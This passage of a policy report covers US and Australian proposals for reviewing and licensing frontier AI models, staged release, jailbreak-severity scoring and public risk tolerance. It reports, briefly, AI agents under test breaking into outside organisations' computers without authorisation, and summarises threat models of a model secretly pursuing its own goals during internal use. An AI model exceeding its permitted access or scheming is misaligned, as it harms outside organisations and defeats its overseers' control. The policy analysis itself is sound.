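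At a meeting on December 3, companies that had signed the AI accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A bad audit would not legally stop a company from releasing a model.

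### The case for voluntary and confidential review

The administration argues that the United States leads the world in AI because its government has refused to burden developers with regulation. But advanced models raise new national security questions, so the June order has agencies work with companies to examine the models and get the best technology to defenders quickly. Stanford HAI warned that setting up the agency and standards for a compulsory scheme could take years. CAISI, by contrast, examined GPT-5.6 within weeks of the order.

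According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review might give agencies time to probe a model before its release and a better chance of finding ways to abuse it. Trusted partners could then use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The report compares covered models to lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics, which governments already watch because they have both civilian and military uses.

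The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but several are plausible. A published test could show hostile governments which kinds of attack American officials fear most and which they cannot detect. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies may also show testers more of a new model if competitors will never see the results, and the order allows for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection.

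These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but much weaker ones for withholding the rules of the review. A driving examiner can keep the route secret while publishing the faults that fail a candidate. The government could likewise publish how long a review lasts, who conducts it, what kinds of ability it measures and how a company may challenge a finding, without revealing the questions.

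Voluntary review also leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review period might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems gives attackers a reason to break into those systems. A company that takes part gets closer help with security but also faces more probing questions about how it built and tested its model.

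### Objections from left and right

Conner, in an article for the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case against the system. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that the president, without explicit authority from Congress, now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

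A voluntary scheme would need no such authority, so this objection depends on whether companies can refuse. Conner argues that the export controls are an implicit threat to any company that refuses. The Defense Department had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the terms on which the military could use its models, and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A company that gives in to such a threat may also have trouble getting help from a court, because it can challenge a formal refusal by the government, but if it agreed to a request, there may be no decision for a judge to review.

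Secrecy makes the problem worse. Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts for national security, but argues that they have a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. It adds that members of Congress need to see the framework to write a law on the subject. In an earlier statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the situation to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

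Secret criteria also leave room for favouritism. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangements outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, similarly fears that a government able to block a company's revenue could use that power to demand concessions, first on safety and then on what a model may say.

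The letter's other complaint is that the arrangement favours large companies. Stan (2026) also argues this in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the framework can plan its tests, staffing and launch date around it, while others must guess. The effect may be modest for now, because a threshold based on advanced hacking ability will mostly apply to the few companies that can afford to train such models. However, a small developer cannot confirm that it is below a secret threshold without asking the NSA.

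The opposite worry is that the reviews are too strict. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. The delays in 2026 are weak evidence for this because they were short, at 12 days for GPT-5.6 and less than three weeks for Fable 5. Uncertainty may do more harm than the delays did. A hospital or bank will hesitate to build its systems around a model that might suddenly become unavailable, and a foreign customer has more reason to hesitate than an American one.

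Most of these critics want the government to do something. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review, and several bills would require some form of review.

### Staged release as a choice of setting

A company that releases a model in stages chooses its deployment setting by deciding who may use the model, which functions to switch off, and what must happen before it relaxes either limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of switching off functions. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's own safety framework. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access on September 3, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

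The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The same underlying model can therefore help a student write an essay and help an approved security specialist attack a copy of a bank's network.

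The releases of 2026 combined these choices in different ways.

| Model | Who had access first | What the company restricted | What allowed access to widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A small number of partners | The whole model | Government approval for groups of partners, after the suspension |
| Fable 5 | The public | Harmful and ambiguous cyber requests | A new classifier and the end of the export controls |
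| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | The whole model | A government evaluation |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying users | Advanced cyber functions | OpenAI's decision to admit more users |

Switching off a function is difficult because defenders and attackers can make the same request. For example, a program's owner may ask a model to find flaws in the program as part of ordinary work. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. The company calls this last group a safety margin. A minor jailbreak usually unlocks only requests in this margin. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older, less capable model.

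Widening the margin blocks more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose people send a model a million programming requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of the attackers' requests and 2 percent of everyone else's lets one attack through and blocks about 20,000 innocent requests. If a wider margin raises those figures to 99.9 percent and 5 percent, the classifier stops about one more attack a day and blocks another 30,000 innocent requests. That could be a good trade if the attack might shut down a power grid, but a poor one if it could only deface a website.

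Anthropic has therefore proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the scale's first criterion, because eight other models could do the same thing. A government could use a scale like this to decide in advance which jailbreaks justify a recall. Companies would then know the standard, though they would have had a large part in writing it.

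The weakest part of staged release is the rule for moving to the next stage. California requires driverless-car companies to drive 50,000 miles before moving to the next stage, even if the figure is arbitrary. No one has published a comparable requirement for frontier models. One would also be hard to write, because a limited preview is a poor test of the main danger, which is misuse. If each of GPT-5.6's 20 partners had made 10,000 requests a day for 12 days, they would have made 2.4 million requests. A clean record over that many would be good evidence about accidents but almost worthless as evidence about misuse, because officials and companies chose the partners for being unlikely to attempt it.

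Developers have to hire people to attack the safeguards instead, but this has limits too. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities), yet within three days of launch the government was responding to a narrower jailbreak.

### How far the reactor analogy holds

Limiting access to a frontier model resembles keeping the land around an early reactor empty, because both keep most people away from a hazard until it is better understood. But siting rules work when the danger is local, engineers can calculate a worst case, and officials can count the people at risk, and frontier models meet these conditions poorly.

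Restricting a model to 20 organisations reduces the number of people who can use it, but not the number it can harm. Someone who steals a password from one of the 20 can use the model to attack a hospital on another continent. If each organisation has a 1 percent chance of such a theft in a year, and the risks are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of them has a theft. With 200 organisations, the chance is 87 percent. Having fewer users lowers the risk, but the protection depends on how well those users guard their access, whereas living 20 miles from a reactor makes people safer even if its operator is careless.

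Software is easier to control than a reactor in one respect. A utility cannot move a finished plant, but Anthropic shut off two models worldwide in an evening. It could do so because the models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled, and customers only sent requests to them. This kind of control depends on nobody else having the weights, the file of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals that file can copy it in hours and run the model without the classifiers.

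Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, study and adapt them. No government can recall the weights afterwards. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 this way on June 9, the letter of June 12 would have stopped new downloads from the company but would not have affected existing copies. A regulator can therefore let a company try out a model on its own servers and reverse that decision later, but it cannot undo a decision to allow the release of open weights. This is a reason to seek more evidence before an open release, but not to ban open releases, because most open models are far less capable than the models in these disputes.

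Safeguards such as classifiers are more like a reactor's containment building than like its distance from people. The Atomic Energy Commission's calculations assumed that the building would survive the accident. Anthropic's case for Fable 5 similarly assumes that no one will find a universal jailbreak, or that the company's monitoring will catch it quickly, though Anthropic expects people to find such jailbreaks eventually. Engineers could measure how much air a reactor building leaked per day, but a classifier's failure rate is harder to measure because it depends on how clever the next attacker is.

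The worst case is even harder to estimate. A reactor holds a known quantity of radioactive material, which limits how much it could release, but no similar quantity limits the harm someone could do by misusing a model. The harm from a cyberattack depends on undiscovered flaws in other companies' software, how many hospitals and banks use that software, and how fast they repair it. A model can also become more dangerous after its release if someone connects it to better tools. Analysts can estimate the damage from one imagined attack, as the AEC did with its maximum credible accident, but they have much less basis for claiming that no credible attack would be worse.

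Unlike distance, limited access is also temporary, because other developers catch up. It mainly gives defenders a head start. If the partners use a new model to find and repair 40 serious flaws a day, a 30-day head start lets them repair 1,200 before attackers can search with the same tool. The benefit is smaller if customers are slow to install the repairs, and it disappears if attackers already have a model that is nearly as good.

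A model can reach outside computers even if its release is held back. In 2026, AI systems under test accessed the computers of outside organisations without authorisation, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents during training and testing, including confirming that a system is contained before it resumes work. A permit required only at release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

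## What would a licence for frontier models in law require?

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might need to license the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development too. They discussed licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. A milder option was an authority that could penalise developers for breaking the standards but would not have to approve each model first.

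The paper's proposed standards would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, check that people can control it, and let outside experts examine it. A fixed procedure would then use the results to determine how widely the model could be released, from unrestricted access to no release. After release, the developer would have to repeat the assessment if important new information appeared. For the most advanced models, the paper suggests stricter conditions, such as avoiding large jumps in ability from one model to the next. A licence would require a developer to satisfy an authority on these points before going ahead.

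The authority also has to decide which developers need to apply. It cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models whose training uses a very large amount of computing power. They concede that their definition of a frontier model is not precise enough for a law.

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 scheme based on aircraft approval, would require a developer to satisfy the regulator on security before training and on the agreed requirements afterwards, and to maintain precautions while the model is in use. It also recommends considering tests at intervals during training to check whether the developer's forecasts of the model's abilities are reliable. If a developer expects a model to be unable to write working cyberattacks and it writes one halfway through training, the regulator learns of the error while training can still be stopped.

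The report justifies using aircraft certification as a model by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had seen only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Aircraft certification has still done far better than most forms of regulation, but its record depends partly on how much checking the regulator does itself.

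### Permission to use a model inside the company

A developer could avoid a release licence by never releasing the model. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved use inside the company among the main problems its scheme would face. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this "internal deployment", meaning that only the organisation that developed a system can use it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems on their own research first, and to keep some of them in-house permanently so that competitors cannot copy them.

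Employees may use a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the company may give the model access to its code and computers. Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals might help build its successors and gain resources without anyone noticing, or a company might use AI to speed up its own research so much that it gains enormous power before governments can respond.

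Both dangers are still hypothetical, but the incidents of 2026 support the narrower claim that a model can harm outsiders before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. To cover that case, a licence for internal use would have to apply to testing as well as everyday work.

Stix and colleagues examined the rules that govern several dangerous products in other industries during research and development. American law often requires permission, or at least notice, long before a sale. Pathogen laboratories must register, and experimental aircraft need special certificates. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical, although small quantities for research are exempt. Purdue University's research reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission even though it sells no electricity.

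Stix and colleagues focus mostly on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, because the harm from these can spread fast and be hard to reverse. They find recurring requirements in these industries to assess risk, share safety information and limit access. They recommend that AI companies test models for scheming before internal use, restrict who may use them, set up oversight bodies and share information with selected government agencies, but they do not propose a government licence.

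Licensing every internal version of a model would be hard, because developers produce new versions constantly. Under the rules for pathogens, a laboratory can get approval to work with a class of organism and then run many experiments without asking again. Once levels of danger had been defined for AI models, an authority could similarly approve a company's security and monitoring for models up to a stated level, and require a new application only for models above it.

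A licensing law might not need a new term for internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. A company would probably dispute that reading in court, so the law should state whether the word covers internal use.

### The proposals of late 2026

The proposals that followed the incidents of 2026 differ most in who has to act before a model can be stopped. This table gives their status in early December.

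| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Power to refuse release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or a substantial change to it | NSA review, with the developer's records and release plans | NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | House bill, in committee |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Release of a covered model | Independent audit against federal standards | Auditor | Yes: no release before the audit | Outline, not a bill |
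| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Outside evaluations and the Commerce Department's case | Federal judge | Yes, if Commerce asks and the judge agrees | Early private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Private assessments and incident reports | Commerce secretary | Yes, by emergency order | House bill, under revision |
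| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Development of the most advanced models | Examiners' checks inside the company | Federal agencies and examiners | No general power | Unsigned policy document |
| Australia's plan | A frontier AI company operating in Australia | Independent evaluations and incident reports | New regulator | None announced | Announcement, no draft law |

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to a licence. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations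 before release, but could release the model if the government did not finish in time.

This deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also repeats a weakness of the 1938 drug law. Congress extended that law's 60-day limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects. The NSA's workload could cause it to miss the deadline. If five developers each submit a new or substantially changed model every two months, the agency would receive 30 a year and, at 60 days each, have about five reviews under way at any time. A better rule might let the developer ask a court for a decision when the agency misses the deadline, instead of letting the developer release the model automatically.

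An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would also have required government testing before a model was deployed. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have had to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, which is a weaker condition than having to pass its tests.

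Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 would let private auditors decide whether a model can be released. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) compares these audits to an outside check of a company's accounts. As in accounting, the reliability of the audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, since an auditor that delays a launch may lose the client.

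The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would deal with this problem by licensing auditors rather than developers. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and each of the largest developers would have to retain one for continuing assessments, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). The commerce secretary could still suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026, gives an overview of this and other bills).

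Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same threshold of harm but requires a judge's order before the Commerce Department can suspend a model. No other federal agency could suspend one. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Under the draft, the department would probably have needed to convince a judge before shutting off Fable 5 in June, and a jailbreak that found a few software flaws might not have met the threshold.

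The FRONTIER Act does not make clear how likely a harm must be to meet its threshold. The text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It is unclear whether a one in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion cyberattack would count. Farmer's graph for reactors gave a permitted frequency for each size of release, so an engineer could tell whether an accident was within the limit. A court would have to decide case by case which risks meet the Act's threshold, and would mostly be judging forecasts. In early November, Baker Botts noted that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

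### Hazard levels for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The policy document, from November, is unsigned, so it is unclear which lawmakers or officials support it.

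The idea comes from two existing systems. The Energy Department classifies its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could seriously affect people outside the site, only those on it, or only those close to the accident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish four biosafety levels for laboratories. At level 1, staff handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola while wearing sealed suits or using sealed cabinets.

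A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much of each radioactive substance it holds, which staff can measure. Biologists know from past infections what Ebola does. An AI model's level would have to come from tests of what it can do, and better tools or instructions may later reveal abilities that the tests missed. The levels would still be useful for choosing safeguards, but the agencies would have to revise a model's level much more often than a virus's.

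The document would also place federal examiners inside the companies to check safeguards as developers build their models, much as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work on site. This could reveal a problem months before a release review would. But a company could still release a model after a bad report, because the document gives the examiners no general power to stop a release. The document comes closer to requiring approval for high-risk military and intelligence systems, which would need independent testing before deployment.

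### Australia's plan

On November 10 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. On the same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Companies would have to:

- maintain security during development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
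- report incidents rapidly
- publish a safety framework
- adapt to updated standards.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with the Australian AI Safety Institute providing technical expertise. Companies would not need approval before releasing a model. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement does not specify which companies the law would cover, what counts as a serious risk, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would start.

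### Prospects in Congress

None of these American proposals has become law. The House bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

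The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid being blocked, which would take at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 House members and 67 senators, including at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In September President Trump said existing powers were adequate. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) read this as a hint that he would not sign new AI rules. Senators were at the time discussing a power to block unsafe models through the courts, as in Anthropic's draft.

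A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes well beyond licensing. It would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a developer to get official approval before a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government ways to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar but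 sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

The Illinois law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028. From January 1, 2027, it also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence. According to the National Law Review (2026), the statement covers matters such as the company's identity, ownership and business locations, but not whether a model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

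The same law requires each large developer to describe its own procedure for approving a release, and the state can fine it up to $3 million for repeatedly breaking its published framework. The state therefore has some power over releases, but because it enforces rules that companies write themselves, a cautious company has a reason to promise as little as possible.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states the strictest bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. This pattern shows what legislatures can pass, but not how much protection the public needs. Even the modest laws may not last, because Anthropic's draft would override some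 state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Trahan's revised bill would reportedly displace only weaker state laws.

### Objections and replies

*Certified Safe* argues for licensing partly because developers know far more about their models than the government or the public does. A company that needs a licence has a strong reason to share what it knows. But the licensing authority must be able to judge the evidence, and critics doubt that anyone yet can. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, found that its main requirements depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues (2026) add that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

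One reply is that an imperfect test can still be worth requiring. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, a dangerous model gets through once in five years instead of every year, and the authority delays about two safe models a year. The test is worth requiring if the dangerous model could cause a disaster and each delay lasts a month, but not if the harm would be small or the delays last for years. However, nobody knows the real error rates, and people may trust a model that passes more than the test justifies. The critics' point is therefore a good reason to improve the tests before making a pass compulsory, and *Certified Safe* includes this among its most urgent recommendations.

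**Government expertise** is also scarce. The FRONTIER Act would use private assessors, but Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only once their market is strong enough to resist capture by the companies they assess. That order seems safer after Boeing, but it requires the government to compete with AI companies for staff. It helps that a single agency would have only a few frontier developers to follow closely.

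Critics also fear that a licence would **protect large companies**. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports the worry that talk of disaster could lead to rules that favour tech giants. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Compliance costs could favour large companies. A $20 million application would take 4 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04 percent from one that earns $50 billion.

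The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects most start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company with a cheaper training method might build a model as capable as a large competitor's and face none of the rules. It would be better to base exemptions on what a company's models can do, if the tests were good enough. Subsidies could help small developers that still need a licence.

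The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes compulsory standards more generally. Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* welcomes her reliance on NIST because its guidance is usually voluntary and easy to update. But under her framework, a developer could not release a covered model until an auditor confirmed that it met the standards, which would make them compulsory in practice. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a softer way to enforce a review, which is to make passing it a condition of government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A company could still release a model that failed, but it would lose a large customer.

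American developers might also challenge a licence as a restriction on free speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court. Courts have not settled whether those conditions apply to AI models. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the government's licensing of encryption code for export violated the right to free speech, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

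Supporters of licensing can reply that they want to regulate what a model enables people to do, such as making a weapon, not the opinions it expresses. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* expressly keeps its examiners out of content moderation. Anthropic's draft would be easier to defend under *Freedman* than the American AI Security Act, because it would require the government to go to court before stopping a release. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would probably have the strongest challenge, since the licence would restrict publication itself.

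Finally, a developer could **move abroad** to avoid licensing. A government can reduce this risk by requiring a licence to sell in its market, as the FDA requires approval for foreign drugs. The Australian plan would apply to any frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Few developers would give up American customers to avoid a licence, but some might skip a smaller market like Australia.

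A licence to develop would be easier to escape than a licence to sell, because a company can train its model in a country that does not require a licence. Controls on sales also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights, since anyone can download them and use them against people in another country. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Cantwell's framework calls for common safety standards with allies and a direct line to China for serious AI incidents. Neither measure would stop these downloads unless the developer's own government also controlled the release.

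## How does public acceptance enter a licensing decision?

A licensed reactor, taxi or AI model can still kill someone. Tests and safety cases help estimate how likely that is, but they can't settle whether the people exposed should have to bear the risk. Regulators have mostly dealt with that question in advance by setting a general limit on risk, with some public involvement, and then judging each applicant against it. Researchers have tried to find a limit the public would tolerate either by studying the risks people already run or by asking people directly.

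### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, Chauncey Starr (1969) argued that society had already found acceptable balances between the benefits and harms of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should reveal those balances. Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. He estimated the benefit of a sport such as skiing from what participants spent on it, and the benefit of electricity from how much national income depended on the supply.

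He drew three tentative conclusions:

- People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.
- The risk of dying from disease, about one in a million per hour, seemed to serve as a yardstick for other risks.

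Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different results. Part of Starr's evidence for the cube came from mining, where accident rates rose steeply with hourly pay. But miners earn most of their pay for the work itself, rather than for its danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for ordinary work, the accident rate rose roughly in proportion to what was left. The same data can fit both rules. If pay rises from $2.50 to $3.00, for example, the cube of the whole wage rises by 73 percent, while the part above $2.00 doubles.

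The 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks was no more reliable. Starr based his line for involuntary risks on four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefits, so he placed them arbitrarily on the benefit scale. Without that point, the best-fitting curve for involuntary risks rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, and the curve for voluntary risks with the power of 1.8. The curves cross, so the size of the gap depends on where one measures it.

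The values assigned to the benefits were also guesses. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

The main objection is that accident records show what happened, not what people knew or wanted, and better data would not remove it. Working in a mine does not show that a miner finds it acceptably safe if the town has only one employer. Car travel became much more common as it became safer, but incomes were also rising, so people may have travelled more by car because they could afford one. Starr attached caveats to his figures, but Otway and Cohen complained that others who cited the figures often left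 the caveats out and treated the formulas almost as laws of behaviour.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tried the other approach in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asking 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, using almost the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

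One group ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 100 meant ten times as risky. A second group did the same for benefits. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or low enough that it could be higher. Anyone who answered "too risky" completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer". Participants also rated each item on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was and how much a person could control it. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task".

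The nine scales overlapped heavily, so the researchers reduced them to two factors. One was dread, which combined a gut feeling of fear with the prospect of many deaths at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which covered risks that were new, delayed or poorly understood. Later studies added lack of control to the dread factor. Slovic reported in *Science* in 1987 that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated.

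The ratings from 2013 show how differently people saw nuclear power and cars, which killed about 33,000 Americans that year.

| What participants judged | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 50 |
| Involuntary (1 = voluntary, 7 = involuntary) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Controllable (1 = uncontrollable, 7 = controllable) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Catastrophic (1 = kills one at a time, 7 = kills many at once) | 6.0 | 4.1 |
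| Dreaded (1 = common, 7 = dreaded) | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| How many times safer it should be (average in each group) | 2.5 and 2.7 | 7.9 and 4.7 |

The last row makes it harder to justify basing a safety standard on dread. Participants dreaded nuclear power far more than cars, yet they asked for a bigger improvement in the safety of cars. They also wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but thought the danger from handguns was about right, even though they had rated handguns the riskiest item of all.

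In 1978 people wanted larger reductions for the risks they rated highest, and tolerated somewhat more risk from things they considered beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber found neither pattern in 2013, when about a quarter of judgements called for more safety, compared with half in 1978. The activities may have become safer, or the Oregon volunteers may have been unusually cautious. But the ranking of risks had hardly changed in 35 years. Surveys like these are therefore fairly good evidence about which qualities of a risk trouble people, but much weaker evidence about how many times safer a technology has to be. Respondents can also ask for cars to be eight times safer without paying for them or accepting a lower speed limit.

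The 30 items did not include AI, but this research suggests that people would make strong demands for its safety, because frontier models are new and poorly understood and bystanders have little control over how others use them.

### Numerical limits in Britain and the United States

After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The revised version divides risks into three regions, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefit, except in extraordinary circumstances. Those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means any further reduction would cost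 grossly more than it was worth.

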